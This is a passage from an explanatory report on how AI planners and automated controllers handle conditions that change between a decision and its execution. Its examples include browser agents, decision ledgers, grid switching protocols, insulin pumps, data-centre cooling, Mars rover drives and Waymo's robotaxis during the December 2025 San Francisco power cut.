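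Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one of the agents that had failed all 14 tests. While the model plans its next action, the browser records every relevant change to the page. Software reads this record immediately before the action. If the record is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. In ten runs of each test, the check prevented every unwanted action. It added less than 0.05 seconds per step, compared with 5 to 15 seconds for the model's reasoning.

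Warning the model in its instructions that pages can change had no measurable effect. The model still chose its action from an earlier picture of the page and received no new one before the click.

The check leaves an unprotected interval of about 0.13 seconds between the last reading of the record and the action. Jiang and colleagues compare this with a planning time of around 10 seconds, which is about 77 times longer. If harmful changes occur at random times, the risk falls by roughly the same factor. As in the gateway experiments, the check can miss a change made just before it if the browser hasn't recorded the change yet.

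This check resembles the widest version, because any recorded change stops the action. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other moving elements can cause needless interruptions. The perfect result covers only unwanted actions, so it doesn't show how many good actions the check would interrupt in everyday use. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers should instead accept an action together with a condition and carry it out only if the condition still holds. This would be the browser equivalent of a version-conditional command. Browser makers would have to add the function, much as the industrial command requires a change to the PLC program.

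### News that arrives after the decision

Some changes first appear as an announcement, such as notice of a power cut planned for the afternoon, rather than as a new value in a database. The system then has to connect the announcement with decisions it has already made. Merimi and colleagues built a "decision ledger" to do this. For each decision, the ledger stores the choice, the time of the action, the deadline for revising the choice, the evidence and some background facts. When news arrives, software matches it to the decisions it seems to concern, and the language model reconsiders those decisions before their deadlines.

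The tests used invented decisions and news, so the correct answers were known. In the most difficult set, 64 of 128 decisions needed to change. Half of the decisive announcements didn't use the names in the decision. Some, for example, used a local name for a district or mentioned only the substation that supplied it.

The simplest way to select news is to compare its words with the text of the decision. Adding all the background facts to the comparison finds more news but also more false matches. As an alternative, Merimi and colleagues had a model write "watch conditions" when it made the decision. These are three to eight events that would prevent the action, with the names of everything the action depends on. The table shows how well each method worked with a strong model and a small one.

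| News passed to the decision | Decisive news delivered | Misleading matches, out of 96 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 correct | Ministral 8B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Matches for the decision's text | 62% | 17 | 78.9% | 55.5% |
| Matches for the text and all background facts | 100% | 89 | 93.0% | 54.7% |
| Matches for the text and watch conditions | 92% | 20 | 91.4% | 61.7% |
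| All news | 100% | 96 | 91.4% | 56.2% |
| Only related news, selected by the researchers | 100% | 0 | 99.2% | 59.4% |

The 50% without news follows from the design, since half of the decisions needed to change and the models had no reason to change any. The other rows depend on both delivery and judgment. Merimi and colleagues express this as

A = (1 − π)K + π[ρS + (1 − ρ)L]

where A is the share of correct decisions and π is the share that should change. K is the share of the remaining decisions that the model correctly keeps, and ρ is the share of decisive news that arrives. S and L are the probabilities that the model makes a needed change with and without that news.

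In the last row of the table, all the decisive news arrived (ρ = 1) and half of the decisions needed to change. Ministral 8B made every needed change but kept only 18.8% of the decisions that should have stood, so its accuracy was 0.5 × 0.188 + 0.5 × 1 = 59.4%. A program that changed every decision whenever it received news, regardless of its content, would have reached 50%.

Most of the errors concerned timing, although the models had received the relevant times and an instruction to ignore changes that were not in effect during the planned activity. In 16 decisions, the related disruption ended before the activity began. Ministral 8B and the much larger Qwen3-235B wrongly abandoned all 16. In another 16, the disruption began after the activity. Ministral 8B abandoned all of these, and Qwen3-235B kept only 31%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors in either group.

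In a factory, maintenance might shut down a compressor from 13:00 to 13:30, while the planner has scheduled a restart for 15:00. A model with this weakness would cancel the restart even though the compressor would be running again by then. Needlessly cancelling the start of a conveyor usually only causes a delay, but cancelling the start of a cooling pump could cause damage.

When an announcement states the times clearly, ordinary software can compare them, so a language model isn't needed for this step. In a different set of 75 decisions, Merimi and colleagues added a rule that removed announcements taking effect after the activity. Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 85.3% to 92.0%, while two stronger models stayed at 97.3% and 98.7%. The gain for Qwen3-235B could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

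Watch conditions could also help an engineer find preconditions that the planner didn't declare, such as the supply of compressed air from another building. However, the ledger in these tests already contained the necessary background facts, and a real plant may have no record of such a connection. The last chance to revise in these tests came half an hour to two hours before the action, so a ledger suits a production order that waits in a queue for hours but can't protect a restart that takes effect a second after the decision. In either case, a ledger can't help if the news arrives after the last chance to revise.

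### Whether language models notice elapsed time

A language model has no clock of its own, so it cannot tell a sensor reading from ten minutes ago from one taken a second ago unless the software adds a time stamp. The errors above show that some models misjudge the timing of a change even when the times are given. They do not show whether a model notices that its own information has become old and asks for an update.

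Direct evidence on this is limited. Merimi and colleagues cite 2026 research by Cheng and colleagues reporting that agents misjudge when enough time has passed to require a new query. A planner that made this mistake would act on an old reading when it could have requested a new one.

In *Words to World*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on tasks with cameras, robot arms, laboratory instruments and household devices, many of them simulated. Two of the 11 kinds of task concern time, such as deciding how long to wait and when to update an earlier observation. In a simulated home, a model controls devices while conditions change. In a medical task, it decides which measurements to request and then identifies a health condition.

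GPT-6 Astra scored highest in the home, at 99.1%, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest in the medical task, at 73.3%. The results depended heavily on the harness, the software that gives the model its observations and carries out its commands. In the home, Claude Opus 5 scored 93.6% with one harness and 45.1% with another. A model's good result therefore can't be assumed to hold in a plant that connects it to equipment through different software. The scores cover the whole task, including choosing devices and interpreting measurements, so they don't measure the model's sense of elapsed time alone.

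*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model recognises that an event mentioned in a long conversation has made older information invalid. For example, a user says that he cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg, without saying that he has stopped cycling. The best model answered 55.2% of 1,200 questions correctly. The models often found the newer information but didn't apply it when they gave advice. A planner with the same weakness might read that a gripper has been replaced and still use the old one's maximum load. *STALE* is a test of memory and inference, not of time, and its models, such as GPT-5.4, are older than those in Dai and colleagues' tests.

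A model's confidence doesn't reveal outdated information either. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, 87% of proposals had a confidence in the highest of ten ranges, and confidence was hardly better than chance at separating safe proposals from unsafe ones. This is unsurprising, because the model couldn't see the change. Asking the planner whether it is sure would therefore add little protection to a conveyor restart.

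## Rules and records from control systems in service

Most of the checks in these experiments are prototypes. Power grids, robots and insulin pumps already follow simpler rules about late commands and old measurements. A few operators have also described how their AI systems handle the gap between decision and execution in daily use.

### Selecting before operating

Electric utilities in North America widely use DNP3, a protocol for communicating with remote equipment, according to *Design and Evaluation of A Cyber-Physical Resilient Power System Testbed* (2020). *Man-in-The-Middle Attacks and Defense in a Power System Cyber-Physical Testbed* (2021) explains that a control centre can use DNP3 to close a breaker either by sending a "select" message that names the device and then an "operate" message, or by sending a single "direct operate" message.

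With the two-step method, the remote station repeats the selection back to the control centre and starts a timer. The station carries out the operate message only if it matches the selection and arrives before the timer runs out. This catches commands that name the wrong breaker and operate messages that are delayed too long in the network.

The method doesn't detect a change in the plant between selection and operation. Suppose the timer allows ten seconds. The control centre selects a breaker at 0 seconds, a crew connects the line behind it to earth at 3 seconds to work on it, and the operate message arrives at 5 seconds. The message matches the selection and arrives within the limit, so the station closes the breaker unless a separate interlock prevents it.

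The timer also starts too late to limit the whole execution gap. A planner could decide at 14:00, wait an hour for approval and then send both messages within a second. Sending two messages gives a person a chance to look at the screen again in between, but software that sends both automatically gains nothing from the extra step unless it rereads the plant's state.

An attacker can also send both messages in the right order. *Distributed Intrusion Detection System using Semantic-based Rules for SCADA in Smart Grid* (2024) lists this as a type of attack, but rates a forged direct-operate message as more severe because it needs no selection.

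### Checks at the switch

IEC 61850, the international standard for communication in electrical substations, also has a select step, which reserves a switch for one sender. No other sender can operate the switch until the reservation ends, but voltages and the positions of neighbouring switches can still change during that time.

A command under this standard can therefore include a request for two further checks by the receiving device. The interlock check tests whether the switch may move, given the positions of other switches. The synchronism check does the same job as the relay at a generator's breaker. Both checks use the state at the time the device handles the command, so they work no matter how old the decision is.

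The device measures the voltages directly, but it often learns the positions of other switches from messages. For those positions it has only a replica, and a switch can move before the message about it arrives. Another weakness is that the sender requests the checks, so if a planner leaves out the request, the device may execute the command without checks. Engineers should configure the device to run the checks every time, for the same reason that D'Agati and colleagues let the operator add preconditions that a planner can't remove.

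*Grid-Aware Islanding and Resynchronisation of AC/DC Microgrids* (2025) shows why the synchronism check belongs close to the breaker. It describes a small grid that can disconnect from the main grid and reconnect later. The planning software uses an estimate of the grid's state that it renews every 100 milliseconds, and the phase can drift by a few degrees between updates. A separate relay checks synchronism at the main breaker just before it closes. An unprotected interval remains after the check, because the permission still has to reach the program that controls the reconnection and the breaker still has to close.

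An interlock of this kind tests conditions only when a device is about to switch. To cover the time afterwards, a plant needs a trip, which turns a device off if a condition fails while it is running. *Automated Checking and Visualization of Interlocks in the ISAC Control System*, an account from 2001 of the controls at a Canadian accelerator facility, gives an example from the vacuum equipment. A device may turn on only if both of these conditions hold:

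- The pressure at one gauge is below 50 millitorr, or below the pressure at a second gauge.
- The second gauge reads less than 150 millitorr, or the system is in a special mode called "rough".

The same entry lists no trip, so this rule won't turn the device off if the pressure rises a second after the device has turned on. That may be safe for this device, but it would be unsafe for a robot arm if a person approached while the arm was moving.

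To find missing preconditions, the ISAC engineers also drafted the conditions in ordinary language, without software variable names, and gave them to the equipment specialists to correct. The same review would suit an AI planner's list of mandatory preconditions, because the person who knows that a gripper depends on a distant compressor may not read code.

### Commands and messages that expire

Another standard, IEC 60870-5-104, carries commands to grid equipment over the kind of network the internet uses, where delays vary. IEC (2006) defines versions of these commands that include a time tag. The tag has seven bytes and covers milliseconds to years, according to BSI, the British standards body. A related three-byte tag covers only milliseconds to minutes, so a receiver that had only this tag would be unable to distinguish a fresh message from one that was exactly an hour late.

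With the full tag, the station can compare the command's time with its own clock and discard the command if the delay exceeds an agreed maximum. This is useful after a broken connection recovers, when the network may deliver a command it has held for half a minute. Like any expiry time, the tag doesn't show whether the plant has changed. The measured delay also excludes the planner's computing time and any wait for approval, unless the software sets the tag to the time of the decision.

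ROS 2, a widely used collection of software for robots, has a similar setting called lifespan. It limits how long a message can take to get from the program that publishes it to the program that receives it. The messaging layer silently drops any message that takes longer. There is no limit by default, so an engineer has to choose one.

The lifespan may not count the time a message spends in the network. DDS, the messaging standard beneath most ROS 2 systems, normally measures a message's age from the sender's time stamp. If it detects that the sender's and receiver's clocks disagree, it may measure from the message's arrival instead.

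Silently dropping expired messages works for a stream of camera images, because a newer image soon follows. It works less well for a single command, because the sender may not learn that the command was dropped. If every message on a channel has the same lifespan, a late stop command is dropped just as a late start command is. D'Agati and colleagues point out that ROS 2 also has "actions", which report progress on a goal and let the sender cancel it. Actions are a better choice for commands, but some program still has to detect that the goal is out of date, and the cancellation has to arrive in time.

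### Old glucose readings

Automated insulin delivery treats diabetes with a glucose sensor, an algorithm that chooses the dose and a pump that delivers it. The algorithm keeps making new decisions, so one missed reading usually matters little. A long loss of readings is more serious, and the system can't simply stop delivering insulin, because going without it for long enough also harms the patient.

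*Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, a 2017 trial protocol, sets an age limit on the sensor readings used to control an insulin pump. If readings become unavailable, the pump switches within 30 minutes to a preprogrammed rate that needs no current reading. This limits the risk of both too much and too little insulin.

A glucose reading can become misleading within half an hour. If glucose falls by 0.1 millimoles per litre each minute (an illustrative rate), a patient whose reading was 7.3 will be at 4.3 after 30 minutes, the level at which the protocol suspends insulin. The protocol reduces this risk by also suspending insulin when glucose is falling rapidly, whatever its level, and by capping the rate of delivery. To guard against readings that are recent but inaccurate, patients compare the sensor with a finger-prick test twice a day and recalibrate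 it if it reads more than 3.0 millimoles per litre too high.

When the sensor signal is lost, a hospital can instead fall back on blood measurements taken by staff. *Feasibility of automated insulin delivery guided by continuous glucose monitoring*, a 2020 trial with premature babies, reports that the longest signal loss during automated control lasted three and a half hours. The algorithm continued with hourly blood measurements from staff, so its data could be up to an hour old. A patient asleep at home has nobody to take these measurements, so the preprogrammed rate is the more realistic fallback there.

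An insulin pump can't take back a dose it has delivered, and the insulin goes on lowering glucose for hours. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps*, a 2019 review, describes a pump that suspends its background delivery for up to two hours when glucose is too low, but this only withholds future insulin. The controller in *Dynamic Insulin Basal Needs Estimation and Parameters Adjustment in Type 1 Diabetes* also acts only through insulin. Some other systems can also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, but it takes time to work and doesn't remove the insulin already delivered.

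Whether an insulin dose is irreversible depends on the patient's situation. Someone who is awake can eat sugar, which may restore an acceptable glucose level. Someone asleep and alone with an insulin-only pump may have no way to correct it. The pump's last check before the dose therefore matters much more at night, for the same dose and delay.

Meals create a form of context drift that no sensor can detect in advance. Many artificial pancreas systems let the patient announce a meal so that the pump can deliver a larger dose of insulin. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, from 2016, lists eating something other than the announced meal among the possible errors. If the patient announces a full plate but eats only half, the dose was right when the pump delivered it but is too large by the time it takes effect. Splitting the dose would allow the system to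 correct the later part, but the patient's glucose would probably rise higher after a normal meal.

The review also recommends that patients be able to stop the automation safely for at least 15 minutes, for example to change a sensor, and that the device show clearly whether the automation is active. A fallback helps less if the patient doesn't know about it, because someone who believes the algorithm is still monitoring their glucose has less reason to check it themselves.

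### A job shop's event log

These rules describe what a system does with old information, but not how often the information is out of date. D'Agati and colleagues' job-shop log provides one estimate for a factory. Besides the one-minute and one-hour rates for idle machines, they calculated rates for other delays and kinds of change. Each rate is the percentage of decisions that were out of date after the given delay.

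| When the decisions come, and what invalidates them | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over idle time; the machine is no longer idle | 0.13 | 0.58 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| The same, without idle periods longer than 8 hours | 0.97 | 3.9 | 19 | 32 |
| At the moment a machine falls idle; it is no longer idle | 14 | 21 | 35 | 43 |
| Evenly over idle time; the next step is for another part | 0.046 | 0.21 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
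| Evenly over idle time; the next step is a breakdown | 0.0022 | 0.0073 | 0.035 | 0.059 |

After a minute, drift affects under 1% of decisions in every row except the one for decisions made as a machine falls idle. After an hour, the share of machines that are no longer idle ranges from 5% to 43%.

An invented example shows why the timing of decisions has such a large effect. Suppose a machine has ten idle periods. Nine last one minute each, and the tenth, over a weekend, lasts 991 minutes. If a planner decides at the start of each period, nine of its ten decisions are out of date within a minute. If decisions are spread evenly over the 1,000 idle minutes, only 1% are out of date within a minute, because only those made in the last minute of one of the ten periods go out of date that quickly. The rate is lower for the same machine and delay because nearly all the evenly spread decisions fall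 in the weekend period.

The log supports this explanation. When D'Agati and colleagues left out idle periods of more than eight hours, the one-minute rate for evenly spread decisions rose from 0.13% to 0.97%. Most of the apparent safety of those decisions came from these long idle periods.

For a planner that assigns work as soon as a machine is free, cutting the delay from an hour to a minute reduces the drift from 43% to 14%. Spreading the decisions evenly would reduce it to 5.4%, even with an hour's delay. A plant usually can't time its decisions this way, because it wants to use free machines promptly. It could reserve a machine while the planner is working, so that nobody else gives it a job. The reservation would need an expiry time, and the machine could still break down.

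The 14% figure may also overstate the problem for a plant that an AI planner schedules alone. In the log, a machine left its idle state because somebody gave it the next job. If the planner assigned the jobs, many of those changes would result from its own decisions. The figure is more relevant where people and software assign work to the same machines.

D'Agati and colleagues then replayed a month of the log, compressed 4,320-fold into about ten minutes, and submitted the same decisions to five gates. The gates were direct release without a check, XAIR with each of its three kinds of version, and XAIR with an atomic commit. After excluding a few decisions for which the correct answer differed between gates, they obtained these results:

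| | Delay of 30 plant minutes | Delay of 240 plant minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated decisions | 35 | 147 |
| Released by direct release | 35 | 147 |
| Released by any of the four XAIR gates | 0 | 0 |
| Valid decisions | 1,963 | 1,852 |
| Refused with a version of everything | 41 | 39 |
| Refused by the other gates | 0 | 0 |

The replay confirms that the checks also work on a sequence of changes from a real plant, which the researchers hadn't arranged to suit the test. It included too few outdated decisions to establish a very low error rate. Zero errors out of 35 is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.9%, and zero out of 147 with a true rate of up to 2.5%. D'Agati and colleagues treat the replay as a sanity check and don't apply its rates to other plants.

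The widest version refused 2% of valid decisions, mostly because the replay compressed time. Updates reached the store 2.81 times a second during the replay, which corresponds to one every 26 minutes in the plant. At the plant's pace, an update would almost never fall in the few milliseconds between validation and the last check. In a working plant whose sensors also wrote to the store, updates would be much more frequent than in this log, and the refusals would return.

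### Cooling decisions every five minutes

By 2018, an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several of Google's data centres. Operators had previously carried out its recommendations by hand, but found that this took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how, every five minutes, software in the cloud takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions and sends the best ones to the data centre.

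Gamble and Gao don't say how long the computation and transmission take. If an action stays in force until the next one arrives, the data behind it are more than five minutes old when the next one replaces it. Cooling can probably tolerate this because temperatures change slowly and the next decision can correct most settings.

The last check takes place in the data centre, where the local control system compares each instruction with its own safety constraints. This catches an action outside the permitted range, even if it results from an error in the cloud software. It might not catch an action that is within the range but suits the conditions of five minutes earlier, not the current ones. That depends on whether the local constraints take the current state into account, which Gamble and Gao don't explain.

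The control system gradually moves to a neutral state if the AI violates a safety constraint, which avoids sudden changes. Operators can also switch from AI control to the ordinary on-site rules at any time. These rules don't depend on the cloud, so they could take over after a lost connection or a bad decision.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a related system at a university and in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Cooling demand at these sites depends on how many people are present, so conditions change faster than in a Google data centre, where demand tends to be fairly stable. The software still decided every five minutes, so data of the same age left more room for drift.

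Their system allows for changes by predicting the highest or lowest value that each monitored quantity will reach over a set period after the action. For a quantity with an upper limit, it permits an action only if

predicted maximum + α × uncertainty ≤ limit

The uncertainty is how much several separately trained networks disagree, and α sets the degree of caution. As an invented example, suppose the predicted maximum water temperature is 7.0°C, the uncertainty is 0.3°C and the limit is 7.5°C. With α = 2, the prediction plus twice the uncertainty is 7.6°C, so the system rejects the action. The rule keeps a margin for the time after the decision, but it works only as well as the predictions. A crowd unlike any in the training data could push the temperature past the limit even though all the networks had agreed.

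The building's own management system made the last check and could change an action before passing it to the equipment. It could also switch back to the conventional controller. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the conventional controller took over when no safe action remained.

The system alternated days with the conventional controller for about three months at each site. It used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept to the comfort limits about as often. This is better evidence than Google's reported savings of around 30%, which are relative to a historical baseline. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings of this kind aren't always comparable. None of these figures measures drift directly, because a cooling system could save energy whether its local checks often reject outdated actions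 or no action ever becomes outdated.

### Two drives on Mars

The gap was much longer for the Perseverance rover's AI-planned drives. At least two hours and 50 minutes passed between transmission and the end of the second drive. Anthropic notes that by the time a new instruction reaches the rover, the rover has already acted on the previous one. The engineers' checks on Earth lengthened the gap further, but neither Anthropic nor JPL says how long they took.

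The last check on Earth combined a simulation with more than 500,000 variables and a review by the engineers, who made only minor changes. At one point, images from the ground showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers divided the route more finely there. Claude had planned from orbital images and hadn't seen the ground images. This was missing information, not context drift, because the ripples were already there when Claude planned the route.

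On Mars, the rover's AutoNav system steers around obstacles between the waypoints. It uses current images, so it can respond to something that the plan missed, but the images show only the view from the rover's position, and it can't plan far ahead. Because the steering is updated as the rover drives, the waypoints can be old, as they can for a robot arm under a fast control loop.

AutoNav is also the fallback for small errors in the plan. Neither account describes what the rover would do if it couldn't reach a waypoint. Standing still would usually be safe, but driving on can be irreversible, as it was for an earlier rover, Spirit, which got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got free. In that situation, checking in advance is worth hours of delay because the delay itself changes almost nothing.

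Two successful drives are too few to show how often such a plan fails. Conditions were also unusually favourable for acting on an old decision, so the drives provide little evidence of how such a plan would perform in a factory or on a street.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, changing conditions on the streets within minutes. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation first. Human "fleet response" agents answer these requests, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

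Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed answers contributed to congestion. Waymo doesn't say how long the cars waited.

Such a wait can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 agents need 15 seconds for each request, so together they answer 200 a minute. At 150 requests a minute, the wait is short. At 300, the backlog grows by 100 a minute, so after ten minutes 1,000 requests are waiting and a new one will wait about five minutes. This is why an average delay from ordinary days is a poor guide to an emergency. In the real case, a single event led many cars to request help at once, so delays were longest while the streets were changing fastest.

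A late confirmation can also be wrong. Waymo says police had to direct traffic by hand at some crossings. If a car requests confirmation that it should treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and an officer starts directing traffic before the reply arrives, "yes" is no longer correct. Waymo describes its remote help as advice, so the car's own software would make the last check before the car moves. No public report describes a car acting on an outdated confirmation during the power cut.

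The fallback caused the harm. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark crossings or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

Waiting in place is a reasonable fallback for one uncertain car but works badly when hundreds do it together. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them might require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote agents deal with each car separately. One car's wait then depends on the agents' answers to several others.

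Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves. Parking is a better fallback than stopping in a lane, but a car has to decide to park while it can still reach the kerb. A time limit on the request for confirmation could help. For example, a car that gets no answer within 30 seconds could start looking for a place to park.

Waymo chose to reduce the number of questions its cars send to human agents. It announced an update that gives the cars data on regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This shortens the gap between decision and execution and should prevent a similar backlog. It also removes a human check that Waymo had added out of caution, so the cars have to rely on their own judgment. Whether that is safer depends on how often the agents had corrected the cars, which Waymo hasn't published.

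The city supervisors' hearing in March 2026 filled few of these gaps. Waymo apologised and described a new system for prioritising problems, but declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had per car.

### Near misses that nobody publishes

Google and Anthropic described their systems after successes, and Waymo described its own after a failure seen across the city. Companies rarely report on ordinary days, when a check rejects an outdated command. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms but don't say how often any of them intervened, so an outsider can't tell whether a local check rejects one action a year or ten a day.

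A useful record would store separately, as XAIR does, whether a command passed validation, whether the gateway released it and whether the controller confirmed its effect. A command that passed validation but failed the last check is a near miss, and a plant could calculate near misses as a share of all commands. If the controller sends no confirmation, XAIR records the effect as unknown. Its log of authorised commands omits stops in the atomic mode, so it isn't a complete history of what the machine received.

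Even this count would need interpretation, because a refusal could reflect a harmless update, as with the widest version in the replay. To measure dangerous drift, the plant would have to record which precondition failed, and it would still miss changes in conditions that nobody had declared. Companies also have reasons to keep these figures private, since a high number of near misses looks bad even when it means the check is working. Aviation has long used confidential reporting to deal with this problem, and operators of AI-controlled machines could do the same without publishing the details of each plant.
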